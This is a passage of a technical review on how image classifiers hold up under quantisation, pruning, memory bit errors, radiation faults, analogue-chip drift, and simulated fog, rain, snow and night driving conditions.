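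Rounding may not explain all the losses, because the quantised networks also received extra training. When the resizing method changed from Pillow's bilinear to its nearest-neighbour, the original ResNet-18 lost 1.1 points, while the LSQ versions lost 4.7 points at 8 bits and 5.0 at 4 bits. If rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit version should have been much closer to the original. A full-precision network with the same extra training would have been a better comparison.

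### Recti-Q: a transformer with 4-bit weights

Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, avoided the problem of extra training by using post-training quantisation. They stored weights in 4 bits, left activations unquantised and used no calibration images. DeiT-small's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.9% on clean ImageNet images and from 39.5% to 33.8% under the strongest contrast corruption. Before rounding, the losses were 0.9 and 5.6 points.

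The published tables show only the corruptions with the largest losses, so 5.6 points is a worst case. The three types of noise cause the next largest losses, from 3.9 to 4.3 points. The table below averages these four corruptions at severity 5. "Repaired" refers to the method described below.

| Weights of DeiT-small | Clean | Four corruptions | Four corruptions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 79.9% | 34.0% | – |
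| 4 bits | 78.9% | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3 bits | 73.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| 2 bits | 4.6% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The effect was clearest in the 3-bit network, which lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy on clean images but about 22 on these corrupted ones. The larger loss was nearly two-thirds of its original accuracy on the corrupted images.

ResNet-50 lost only 0.15 points under impulse noise, but its convolutions probably kept their full precision, so this result is weak evidence of how well quantised convolutions work. Its file shrank only from 97.8 to 91.0 MB, whereas storing every weight in 4 bits would have reduced it to about an eighth of its size. Storing only the final layer's roughly 2 million weights in 4 bits would save about 7 MB, which matches the reduction. DeiT-small's file shrank from 84.2 to 26.2 MB, also less than full 4-bit storage would allow, so some of its weights may have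 kept a higher precision too.

To repair the damage, Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues left the quantised network unchanged and trained a small adapter next to its final layer. The adapter uses the same features as that layer and adds a correction to the score of each class:

new scores = quantised scores + (α ÷ r) × B × A × features

A and B are small matrices of trained weights, r is the number of values passed between them, and α sets the strength of the correction. Training used 5% of the clean ImageNet training images and no corrupted ones. The adapter added only 0.34 MB, so a company could send it to devices as an update.

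The repair recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost under contrast, but only 0.3 to 0.4 of the roughly 4 points lost under each type of noise. An adapter at the end of the network can reweight the features that remain but cannot restore information that earlier layers have lost.

Under impulse noise, the adapter raised the quantised ResNet-50's accuracy from 19.7% to 27.0%, compared with 19.8% for the original network. Quantisation had lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so most of this gain cannot come from repairing quantisation damage. Extra training of the final layer may also explain some of DeiT-small's recovery. Testing the same adapter on the original networks would show how much that training contributes.

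### Cases where quantisation helps

Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, found instead that quantisation improved robustness to corruptions on average. They applied 16 quantisation methods to ten CLIP-type models, simulating 8-bit weights and activations. On CIFAR-10 images corrupted at severity 3, the average relative improvement was 8.9%. Robustness to natural shifts, such as drawings and unusually difficult photographs, became slightly worse.

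Their explanation is that rounding errors drown out the weakest features, which often describe fine detail. The model then relies more on coarse features such as overall shape, which survive noise and blur better. But it may also rely more on the background. Models did worse on photographs of animals in unexpected surroundings than in ordinary ones, and standard quantisation methods widened this gap, especially with 4-bit weights.

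The average gain of 8.9% excludes quantised models that lost 2% or more on clean images, and half of the methods also involved further training. The result is still good evidence that 8-bit quantisation need not reduce robustness, but it does not contradict the losses at 3 and 4 bits in Recti-Q.

Da Silva and colleagues also found that 31 of their 45 compressed CIFAR-10 networks had a mean corruption error (mCE) no worse than the uncompressed original's. On CIFAR-100, however, plain 8-bit post-training quantisation worsened the mCE of all three designs they tested.

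### Vision transformers at 4 bits

Quantising the activations as well as the weights makes 4-bit quantisation much harder. *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (Kuang and Wong, 2026) compared four small transformers with the same basic design but different training. Two were first trained on ImageNet-22k, a larger collection with about 22,000 classes. All four were quantised with RepQ-ViT, a post-training method from 2023.

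| Network and training images | 32 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | 8-bit weights, 4-bit activations | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3, ImageNet-22k first | 82.7% | 82.6% | 81.4% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 65.3% |
| DeiT3, ImageNet only | 81.3% | 81.2% | 80.1% | 74.8% | 74.1% | 66.9% |
| ViT, ImageNet-22k first | 81.3% | 81.2% | 80.3% | 75.5% | 73.2% | 64.8% |
| DeiT, ImageNet only | 79.8% | 79.7% | 78.8% | 74.8% | 73.4% | 67.9% |

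At 8 bits, the losses were at most 0.2 points, smaller than the 1.1 points that *SysNoise* found for a larger transformer. At 4 bits, they ranged from 11.9 to 17.4 points, and the network that was least accurate before quantisation became the most accurate. A team should therefore choose between networks after quantising them. 4-bit activations did more damage than 4-bit weights in three of the four networks, but less in the other.

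Kuang and Wong suggest that DeiT's heavy data augmentation made it less sensitive to small changes in its weights. The networks differ in several other training settings, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of augmentation.

Quantisation also made low confidence a less reliable sign that an image was unfamiliar. The two networks trained on ImageNet-22k lost 15.0 and 19.2 points at 4 bits on a measure of how well confidence separates unfamiliar images from ImageNet images. The same designs trained only on ImageNet lost 9.5 and 12.0 points. A system that hands uncertain images to a person may therefore need a new confidence threshold after quantisation.

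Much of the accuracy loss comes from the quantisation method. The next table shows accuracy after post-training quantisation, with weights and activations at the same precision. Before quantisation, ViT-Base scores 84.5% and DeiT-small 79.9%.

| Method | ViT-Base, 4 bits | DeiT-small, 4 bits | DeiT-small, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTQ4ViT (2022) | 30.7% | 34.1% | 0.1% |
| RepQ-ViT (2023) | 68.5% | 69.0% | 0.1% |
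| Wu and colleagues | 82.4% | 76.4% | 68.8% |

Wu and colleagues replaced GELU with a simpler function that sets negative values to zero. They then adjusted the neighbouring layers to reproduce the original outputs within a smaller range, giving the most weight to errors that would most change the network's final output.

*DAQ* (2026) lists a slightly better result for another method, FIMA-Q, with which ViT-Base keeps 83.0% accuracy at 4 bits, a loss of 1.5 points. *Joint Post-Training Quantization of Vision Transformers with Learned Prompt-Guided Data Generation* (2026) reports further gains from adjusting all layers together, so that later layers can compensate for errors in earlier ones. The advantage is largest at very low precision, including weights with three possible values. Using artificial calibration images instead of real ones usually lowered accuracy by 1–2%, which may be acceptable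 when the training data are private.

Training-time methods can avoid the accuracy loss at 4 bits. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) lists accuracies of 80.9% and 81.1% for DeiT-small with two such methods, about a point above the original model, probably because of the additional training. At 2 bits, the same methods reach 72.1% and 75.7%. Smaller networks lose more accuracy. In *StableQAT* (2026), DeiT-tiny fell from 73.8% to 73.1% at 4 bits, 69.8% at 3 bits and 56.3% at 2 bits.

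These are all scores on clean images. A 4-bit network that matches its original there still needs a test on corrupted images.

### Pruning

Pruning sets some weights to zero, usually those closest to zero. A device can then skip them or store them compactly if its software supports this.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) gradually pruned ResNet-50 during training on ImageNet. The scores on corrupted images are averages over five severity levels.

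| Test images | No pruning | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7% | 75.0% | 72.6% |
| Brightness | 69.5% | 67.5% | 64.1% |
| JPEG compression | 65.8% | 63.5% | 60.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 42.0% | 32.9% |
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 37.9% | 25.3% |

Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on clean images and by 16.9 points on images with impulse noise. With changed brightness or JPEG compression, the drop was only slightly larger than on clean images.

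Accuracy also changed unevenly across classes, which the average does not show. With half the weights removed, clean accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 170 of the 1,000 classes gained or lost significantly more than the average. With 90% removed, the number rose to 637. Post-training quantisation to 8-bit integers affected 119 classes, although overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. At the study's significance level, about 50 classes would show such a difference by chance, so 8-bit quantisation had a modest effect, while heavy pruning had a large one.

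Pruning was less harmful in later experiments on smaller images. In *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (2024), removing single weights or whole filters left robustness on corrupted CIFAR-10 images unchanged or improved it. Removing whole channels made one network, ResNet-164, less robust at high pruning rates. Da Silva and colleagues found that removing half the weights gave the lowest average mCE of all their methods on CIFAR-10. But their pruned networks always trained for the full 30 rounds, while the originals could stop early, so the extra training may account for some of the improvement.

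The difference between the datasets is plausible, because a network that separates only ten classes needs fewer of its weights. In Hooker and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, removing 90% of the weights lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points.

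## Memory faults and drifting analogue weights

Unlike quantisation, hardware faults change a network's weights by accident, and each device has its own errors. How long an error lasts depends on its cause:

| Cause | What goes wrong | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Low memory voltage | Weak memory cells return the wrong bit | Mostly as long as the voltage stays low |
| Radiation hitting a stored weight | One or more bits flip | Until the device reloads the weight |
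| Radiation hitting a calculation | An intermediate value changes | Usually one image |
| Radiation damage or ageing | A circuit no longer works properly | Until someone replaces the part |
| Faulty processor | A calculation gives a wrong result | Varies, and the fault may come and go |
| Drift in an analogue chip | Nearly all weights shrink | Until the device reprograms them |

*ESupNNet* (2026), a study of error detection for spacecraft, divides radiation faults into soft errors, such as flipped bits in working memory, and hard errors, which damage the device.

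### Random bit errors in low-voltage memory

The energy used per memory access varies roughly with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 16% saves about 30%. Below a certain voltage, however, memory cells start to fail, and the failure rate rises exponentially as the voltage drops. Small manufacturing differences determine which cells fail first, so the pattern of failures differs from chip to chip.

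Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, model these failures with a single number p. Every stored bit flips with probability p, independently of the others. The simulation has four steps:

1. Quantise the weights and list their bits.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each bit, and flip the bit if the number is p or less.
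3. Convert the bits back into weights and run the test images through the network.
4. Repeat with new random numbers, 50 times in this study, and report the average accuracy and its spread.

If the tester keeps the same random numbers and lowers p, some flips disappear and no new ones appear. This matches a real chip, where raising the voltage repairs some cells and leaves the weakest ones faulty.

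If each bit flips independently with probability p, the chance that an 8-bit weight has at least one flipped bit is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. At p = 1%, this is 7.7%, and a network with 5.5 million such weights would have about 440,000 flipped bits.

The damage depends on which bit flips. In the earlier 8-bit example, a weight of 0.33 became the integer 60, which stands for 0.331. Flipping the lowest bit gives 61, or 0.336, an error of one quantisation step. Flipping the highest bit, which holds the sign, gives −68, or −0.375, an error of 128 steps.

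A bit flip can change an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number far more, because some of its bits store an exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.33 into about 10³⁸. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites earlier simulations in which flips in the high exponent bits disproportionately damaged a network's output.

Error-correcting codes store extra check bits with each block of memory. The common type, SECDED, can correct one wrong bit per block but can only detect two. A 64-bit block holds eight 8-bit weights. At a bit error rate of p = 1%, 13.5% of these blocks contain two or more errors, compared with about 0.002% at p = 0.01%. These codes therefore work well against rare faults but not against the frequent faults caused by deliberately lowering the voltage.

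### Training a network to tolerate bit errors

Stutz and colleagues tested three remedies, mainly on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network of 5.5 million weights. The table shows average accuracy. Each row adds one remedy to the row above.

| Method, 8-bit weights | No errors | p = 0.5% | p = 1% | p = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantisation | 95.6% | 75.2% | 27.4% | 12.6% |
| Robust quantisation | 95.7% | 88.7% | 68.0% | 31.4% |
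| Weight clipping | 95.2% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 87.8% |
| Training with bit errors | 95.1% | 93.6% | 92.6% | 91.4% |

**Robust quantisation** fits the grid to the smallest and largest weights in each layer and rounds weights to the nearest unsigned integer instead of truncating them. These choices hardly affect clean accuracy but can greatly affect accuracy under bit errors. At p = 0.05%, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 14.0% with one grid for the whole network, but was still 94.5% with a separate grid for each layer. A shared grid has to cover the largest weight in the network, so a bit flip in a layer of small weights can cause a huge error.

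Rounding mattered even more at 4 bits. Cutting off the decimals instead of rounding properly reduced clean accuracy by only 0.5 points, but at p = 0.05% it reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 9.6%.

**Weight clipping** keeps every weight between −0.1 and 0.1 during training. Stutz and colleagues argue that it helps because a clipped network has to use more of its weights to reach high confidence, so each one matters less. Smaller weights alone would not help, because the grid shrinks with them and a flip remains just as large in proportion. When Stutz and colleagues trained networks with a clipping limit of 0.15 to aim for only 90% confidence, accuracy at p = 1% fell from 86.9% to 70.6%, which supports their explanation.

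**Training with bit errors** runs each batch of images through the clean weights and through a copy with fresh random flips, then uses both results to update the clean weights. The flips have to change during training. A network trained with one fixed pattern at p = 2.5% scored 92.6% with that pattern but only 38.4% with new random patterns. Training on the faults of one chip would therefore not protect a network that runs on many chips.

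With 8-bit weights, the remedies saved about 20% of the energy used for memory access and lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. With 4-bit weights, they saved about 30% and lowered accuracy by less than 2.5 points. An extended version of the work, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021), reduced these losses to 0.8 and 2 points by using a separate clipping limit for each layer. The percentage of energy saved across a whole device would be smaller, since the savings apply to memory access. The extended version also simulates bit errors in input images and intermediate values, which share the same memory, and reports that similar training limits the damage.

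To test the random model, Stutz and colleagues took maps of the faulty cells in real memory chips and applied them to the weights in software. On the first chip, a network trained with random errors scored 93.0% at an error rate of 0.86% and 90.6% at 2.75%. On the second, it scored 94.0% at 0.14% and 91.0% at 1.08%.

The second chip therefore did almost as much damage at 1.08% as the first did at 2.75%. Its errors lined up in columns, which can affect the highest bit of many weights at once, and they mostly turned 0s into 1s. Random flips are a reasonable first test, but they can underestimate the harm from a chip whose errors follow a regular pattern.

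The model treats all low-voltage errors as persistent, but in the published measurements only 45% of the errors on the first chip were classed as persistent at its higher error rate. On the second chip, the share was about 10% at an error rate of 1.01%.

### What can be guaranteed

A test covers only a sample of images and fault patterns. Stutz and colleagues derive a limit on how far the true average error can exceed the measured one. With n test images, l random fault patterns and a probability of at least 1 − δ:

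true error < measured error + √(ln((n + 1) ÷ δ) ÷ n) × (√l + √n) ÷ √l

For 10,000 images, 50 bit-error patterns and 99% confidence, the margin is 56 percentage points, which makes the guarantee almost useless. With a million patterns, the margin shrinks to about 4 points. The formula is very conservative. For the network trained with bit errors, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 50 patterns was only 0.3 points at p = 1%.

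Other researchers have proved that a predicted label stays the same as long as no weight changes by more than a set amount. These certified bounds suit small changes to every weight, such as rounding. They work poorly for bit errors, because flipping a weight's highest bit moves it by half the range of representable values. Gaussian noise, the usual model for analogue chips, has no maximum, so these bounds can cover it only with a certain probability.

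### Fault-injection tools

Fault injection means inserting faults on purpose to see what they do. Testers can do this at several levels:

- **In the neural network software.** A program changes weights or intermediate values. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) uses this method because it is fast and works without details of the hardware, but acknowledges that it is less accurate.
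- **In a simulated chip.** A program flips bits in the chip's registers or logic gates and follows the consequences. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, use this approach to separate faults that only shift the output numbers from faults that change the label. Designers can then protect the most sensitive registers first.
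- **In a particle beam.** Real particles hit a real chip. According to *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020), test beams deliver 10,000 to 10 million times as many neutrons as arrive at sea level. One hour in the beam therefore corresponds to between about 1 and 1,100 years of normal exposure.

A neutron beam produces realistic faults, but the tester usually observes only their effect on the output, so it helps to combine beam tests with deliberate fault injection. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) measures how often a neutron beam flips bits in a chip that classifies handwritten digits, then injects faults at that rate in a controlled experiment. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) compares beam tests of object detectors with faults injected in software. It reports that one particle could affect many parallel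 calculations in a graphics processor, and that a software tool could reproduce the serious errors from the beam.

Simple tools often simulate memory faults by flipping one bit at a time. *TreeFI* (2026) reduces the computation these tests need by grouping values that respond similarly to a flip and testing samples from each group. But it leaves out faults that change several bits together.

A faulty processor can produce wrong results without crashing or showing an error message, which is called silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes more than three million hours of simulation in which faults hit the logic gates of a modern graphics processor. Single-bit flips were a minority of the resulting bit-flip errors, so flips of several bits at once may be more common when a processor is faulty. Some faults instead produced zero, infinity or an invalid number.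 A test that flips single bits in stored weights is therefore poor evidence of how a classifier will perform on a processor that calculates wrongly.

### Bit flips in vision transformers

The choice of bits also matters in tests of transformers. *GoldenTransformer* (2025), a tool for injecting faults into transformers, has a severity setting that sets the probability of flipping a bit in a weight's mantissa, the part of a floating-point number that holds its digits. Such a flip changes an ordinary weight by at most 50%, so a network that passes this test could still fail when an exponent bit flips.

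*Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) tests bit flips in the 32-bit weights of ViT, DeiT and Swin. Its method needs no extra memory because it replaces the lowest bit of each weight with a parity bit, which shows whether the number of 1s is odd or even. A single flip changes the parity, so the program can detect it. The protected networks stayed reliable up to about one flipped bit in 100,000, or some 27,500 flips in a network with 86 million weights. Swin was more vulnerable than the other two.

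The experiment never flipped the highest exponent bit, because that often produces infinite or invalid values. Parity would detect such a flip, but the unprotected networks would probably do worse in practice than in this test.

Random flips are also not the worst case, since an attacker who chooses the bits can do similar damage with far fewer flips.

### Classifiers aboard satellites

Satellites receive much more radiation than devices on the ground, and nobody can replace a damaged chip in orbit. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) notes that neural networks may tolerate some bit errors but fail sharply when a fault hits a critical weight, intermediate value or control circuit.

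In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) put an unprotected chip in a proton beam while it ran ResNet-20 on ten CIFAR-10 images in turn. Seven faults interrupted the program, and the team had to restart the software, reboot the board or switch the power off and on.

A silent fault was harder to notice. For 39 images in a row, the chip returned a class that none of the ten images belonged to. It kept its normal pace, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. The experiment is too small to give a reliable rate for such faults, but it shows that checking whether the program is still running can miss them. Regularly classifying an image with a known label would probably have exposed this one.

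Spacecraft can limit lasting errors by scrubbing, or checking the memory at intervals and correcting it. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) points out that scrubbing takes up memory bandwidth and leaves gaps between checks. Running several copies of a network and taking a vote uses more power, and a fault common to all the copies can still make the vote wrong. Giving the most sensitive layers the most protection takes fewer resources, and the survey describes this approach for a satellite system called RedNet.

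Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, repair quantised weights during use without storing a spare copy. If the network's typical error may grow by 5%, the method allows 2.04 times as long between scrubs, and SECDED allows 1.62 times as long. If the error may grow by 50%, the factors are 1.96 and 1.07. SECDED loses most of its benefit because more blocks then contain several flipped bits, which it cannot correct. The networks tested predicted numbers instead of classes, so the factors may differ for a classifier.

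### Weights stored as conductances

Moving weights between memory and processor can take more time and energy than the arithmetic. Analogue in-memory chips avoid this by calculating inside the memory. They store each weight as the conductance (how easily current flows) of a tiny device and apply the inputs as voltages. Each device passes a current equal to voltage × conductance, and the currents in a column add up on a shared wire, so the column multiplies and adds in one step. Conductance cannot be negative, so many chips use two devices per weight and subtract one current from the other.

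In phase-change memory, an electrical pulse melts part of a crystal, which then cools into a glassy form that conducts poorly. The size of the glassy region sets the conductance, but the result is never exact. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, model this programming noise with a formula fitted to real devices:

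programmed conductance = target + σ × ξ
σ = 0.263 + 1.965r − 1.173r² microsiemens

Here r is the target divided by the largest conductance, and ξ is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1. For a weight halfway up the range, σ is 0.95 microsiemens. If the range ends at 25 microsiemens, the target is 12.5 microsiemens and the typical error is 7.6% of the weight.

After programming, the glassy material slowly rearranges itself and the conductance drifts down:

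conductance after t seconds = programmed conductance × ((t + 20) ÷ 20)^(−ν)

The drift exponent ν is usually between 0.05 and 0.1 in this model. With ν = 0.05, conductance at one day is about 66% of its value at 20 seconds. Drift slows over time, so the weights shrink by about the same factor between one second and one hour as between one hour and one year. Each reading also adds random noise, which grows slowly with time.

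### Why rescaling corrects only part of the drift

The common remedy for drift is to rescale the outputs. The chip measures its total output for a fixed input just after programming and again later, then multiplies all its results by the ratio of the first measurement to the second. If every device drifted by the same factor, this would remove the error.

But ν differs from device to device. Suppose two equal weights have exponents of 0.04 and 0.06. After a day they have fallen to 72% and 61% of their original values, or 66% on average. Rescaling by 1 ÷ 0.66 restores the average but leaves one weight 8% too large and the other 8% too small. Rescaling doesn't remove the random noise either. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022) finds that calculation errors on a real chip keep growing despite rescaling. The chip's precision was comparable to that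 of a digital chip with 3- to 4-bit weights.

Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on a classifier in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*. They trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with random noise added to its weights, then programmed all 361,722 weights into a phase-change chip. They read the weights back repeatedly over a day and ran the rest of the network in software.

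| Correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, 25 seconds after programming | 93.75% |
| None, after about 1,000 seconds | about 10%, no better than guessing |
| Rescaling, over one day | above 92.6% |
| Updated normalisation, over one day | above 93.5% |

With the chip's average exponent of 0.06, the weights would keep about 80% of their strength after 1,000 seconds. The network still fails because the signal weakens again in every layer. The last method in the table runs 2,600 training images through the chip and updates the averages and variances that the network uses to normalise its intermediate values. This corrects each channel separately, so it removes more of the error than a single factor for the whole layer.

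### Larger networks on simulated analogue chips

Most of the evidence for ImageNet comes from simulations. Rasch and colleagues simulated phase-change chips with rescaling and compared unchanged weights with weights retrained under simulated hardware errors.

| Network | Digital | Unchanged, 1 hour | Unchanged, 1 year | Retrained, 1 hour | Retrained, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 52.1% | 45.0% | 67.8% | 64.7% |
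| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 67.5% | 61.8% | 75.2% | 72.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 52.6% | 40.2% | 71.8% | 63.9% |

Retraining recovered most of the loss, but drift still cost DenseNet-121 almost 8 points between the first hour and the end of the year.

In simulations by Rasch and colleagues, noise in the inputs and outputs lowered accuracy more than noise in the weights when each type of error was increased separately until the total calculation error was the same. A test that adds noise only to the weights may therefore be too mild. Every network tolerated 0.27% of devices being stuck at zero, but accuracy dropped noticeably in some large convolutional networks when as few as 0.02% were stuck at a high or random value.

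*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) studies how to train networks to tolerate weight noise in general. It finds that training with unusually strong noise gives better results, and that varying the strength during training helps when the noise is large.

Retraining takes time and needs training data. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) avoids it by changing how the chip represents the weights. A few large weights force all the others into a small part of the conductance range, just as outliers coarsen a quantisation grid. The method mixes the weights so that none is much larger than the rest, then reverses the mixing digitally after the analogue step. It also subtracts the average input before that step and adds its contribution back digitally.

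In a simulation of resistive memory, another type of analogue memory, the accuracy of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 fell from 84.5% to 37.4% one day after programming. Errors from the 6-bit converters that read the outputs contributed to the drop, along with drift. The new method raised accuracy to 82.9% with less than 1% more operations. For ResNet-50 on simulated phase-change memory, the method reached 73.7%, close to the 74.7% that Rasch and colleagues achieved with retraining.

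Uncorrected chips do worse in longer simulations. In *VeRA+* (2026), ResNets with 4-bit weights and activations lost more than 80% of their CIFAR-100 accuracy after ten simulated years of drift, and ResNet-50 did even worse on ImageNet. A text transformer largely kept its performance, but this does not show that vision transformers resist drift. A small digital correction recovered much of the lost accuracy.

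Better devices could reduce drift in the readings. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) describes a design with a conducting layer beside the phase-change material. Current can flow through this layer instead of the glassy region, so the reading depends less on the part that drifts.

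## Weather, glare and dirt on the lens in road scenes

Most road weather alters the light before it reaches the sensor. The effect usually depends on an object's distance, which a simulation has to estimate or ignore.

### Fog

Fog droplets scatter part of an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight into it. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added fog to street photographs with the standard model, which combines both effects at every pixel:

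I = J × t + A × (1 − t)
t = e^(−βd)

- I is the brightness that the camera records in fog.
- J is the brightness of the same point in clear air.
- A is the atmospheric light, meaning the brightness of the fog itself.
- t is the transmission, the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.
- d is the distance to the object in metres.
- β is the attenuation coefficient, which is larger in thicker fog.

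Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 0.05, or 2.996 ÷ β. Fog is defined as having a visibility below 1 km, so its β is at least 0.003 per metre. At a visibility of 100 m, β is about 0.03 per metre. The table shows how such fog affects the view of a 60 cm wide sign through the 8 mm lens from the earlier examples.

| Distance | Contrast that remains (t) | Width of the sign |
|---|---|---|
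| 10 m | 74% | 160 pixels |
| 25 m | 47% | 64 pixels |
| 50 m | 22% | 32 pixels |
| 100 m | 5% | 16 pixels |

Fog reduces the contrast between points at the same distance to a fraction t of its original value, because it adds the same amount of light, A × (1 − t), to each point. Suppose the white of a sign has a brightness of 0.9, its black digits 0.1 and the fog 0.8. At 50 m, the white becomes 0.82 and the digits 0.64, so the difference between them falls from 0.80 to 0.18.

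As with blur, the formula is correct only for light, not for finished pixel values. With a tone curve of γ = 2.2, the white and the digits have pixel values of 243 and 90 in clear air and 233 and 209 in fog, so only 16% of the difference remains. Applying the formula directly to the pixel values leaves 22%, which makes the simulated fog too mild in this example.

Adding fog to a clear photograph can also leave the image with too little noise. The formula multiplies the photograph's noise by t along with the signal, but in real fog the scattered daylight adds its own shot noise. If white corresponds to 10,000 electrons, the digits on the sign at 100 m differ from its white background by about 400 electrons, and the noise is about 90 electrons.

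The fog in ImageNet-C ignores distance, so a sign 10 m away loses as much contrast as one 100 m away. The fog is strong even at its mildest level. Based on measurements by Becker and colleagues, the typical pixel is off by about 20% of the full range of pixel values at level 1 and 26% at level 5.

### Fog from depth maps

Sakaridis and colleagues started from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes photographed with two cameras side by side. A program can estimate depth from how far each object shifts between the two views. These estimates contain errors and large holes, which the method repairs in several steps:

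1. It discards the depth of any pixel whose colour differs too much between the two views.
2. It divides the photograph into about 2,000 small regions of similar colour.
3. It fits a flat surface to each region that has enough valid depth values.
4. It gives every other region the surface of a nearby region with a similar colour.
5. It converts depth to distance, calculates t and smooths the result without blurring it across the edges in the photograph.

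The resulting collection, Foggy Cityscapes, has 20,550 images, 550 of which have carefully refined fog and detailed labels. Mistakes in distance strongly affect contrast. If the program places a sign at 30 m instead of 50 m, the sign keeps 41% of its contrast instead of 22%.

Later methods reduced such errors in simulated fog. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Foggy Scene* (2019) uses Cityscapes' hand-drawn object outlines to keep the fog from spilling over the edge between a near object and a far one. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) adds fog to computer-generated streets. The exact distance of every pixel is known, so the fog has no gaps, but the streets are artificial.

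Training on Foggy Cityscapes, a dataset for segmentation and object detection, significantly improved segmentation of 101 real foggy driving photographs. Removing the fog with a dehazing program before segmentation brought only a marginal further gain. Comparable results for classifiers are lacking.

Testing a sign classifier often doesn't require a depth map. A sign is small and flat, so one value of t is enough for the whole sign, and if its real size is known, its width in pixels gives its distance. A 60 cm sign that is 32 pixels wide in this camera is 50 m away and should keep 22% of its contrast. Using the same t for every cut-out would add too much fog to large, nearby signs and too little to small, distant ones. The background in each cut-out is farther away than the sign and needs more fog.

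The standard model assumes that the fog is uniform and that the atmospheric light, A, is the same everywhere. The second assumption generally holds only in daylight. At night, headlights brighten the fog just in front of the car and halos form around street lamps, so a night simulation has to calculate the light from each lamp.

### Rain and snow

Raindrops fall fast enough that a camera records them as streaks. A drop 2 mm wide falls at about 6.5 metres per second. During a 1/100 second exposure it falls 6.5 cm, which makes a streak 35 pixels long if the drop is 5 m from the example camera. The streak is faint because the drop covers any one point along it for only about 3% of the exposure. At 1/1,000 second, the streak is 3.5 pixels long and ten times as strong. A rain overlay should therefore match the camera's shutter speed.

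Distant raindrops are too small to appear separately, but together they act like thin fog and lower the contrast of distant objects. A wet road also reflects lamps and signs, which can put an upside-down image of a light below the real one.

The simplest simulation of rain draws semi-transparent streaks over the whole photograph. Physical rendering places drops at different distances, calculates each streak from the drop's size, its speed and the exposure time, and adds haze for distant drops. A driving simulator can also model the wet road, because it stores the shape and material of every surface.

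Snowflakes hide more than raindrops do. A flake 1 cm wide falling at 1 metre per second moves only its own width in 1/100 second, so it blocks much of the light from behind it. At 2 m from a standing car, the flake is about 13 pixels wide in the image and could cover a digit on a distant sign.

Settled snow is harder to simulate. It turns the surroundings white, which can lead auto exposure to darken the picture, and it can stick to signs. An overlay of falling flakes leaves out both effects, but simulators and image-generating models can include them. If snow covers the whole face of a speed-limit sign, nobody can read the number, so the image does not belong in a test of accuracy. A system should still report that it cannot read the sign.

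### Night, low sun and flickering lamps

Night scenes combine the noise and blur of dim light with extreme contrast. Headlights and street lamps can saturate the sensor while the roadside in the same frame is nearly black. A reflective sign may shine in the car's own headlights while its surroundings are too dark to make out.

The usual shortcut for simulating night is to darken a daytime photograph. This keeps the sun's shadows and adds no lamps. As with Yoshimura and colleagues' raw images, it also gives too little noise unless the program adds the missing part. A driving simulator can light the scene with headlights, and an image-generating model can turn a day photograph into a night one, though the model may change the objects in it.

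When the sun is low and behind a sign, the side facing the camera is in shadow, and auto exposure may turn it into a dark silhouette against the sky. Sunlight that enters the lens also reflects between the glass surfaces and scatters off any dirt, which spreads a veil of light over the picture.

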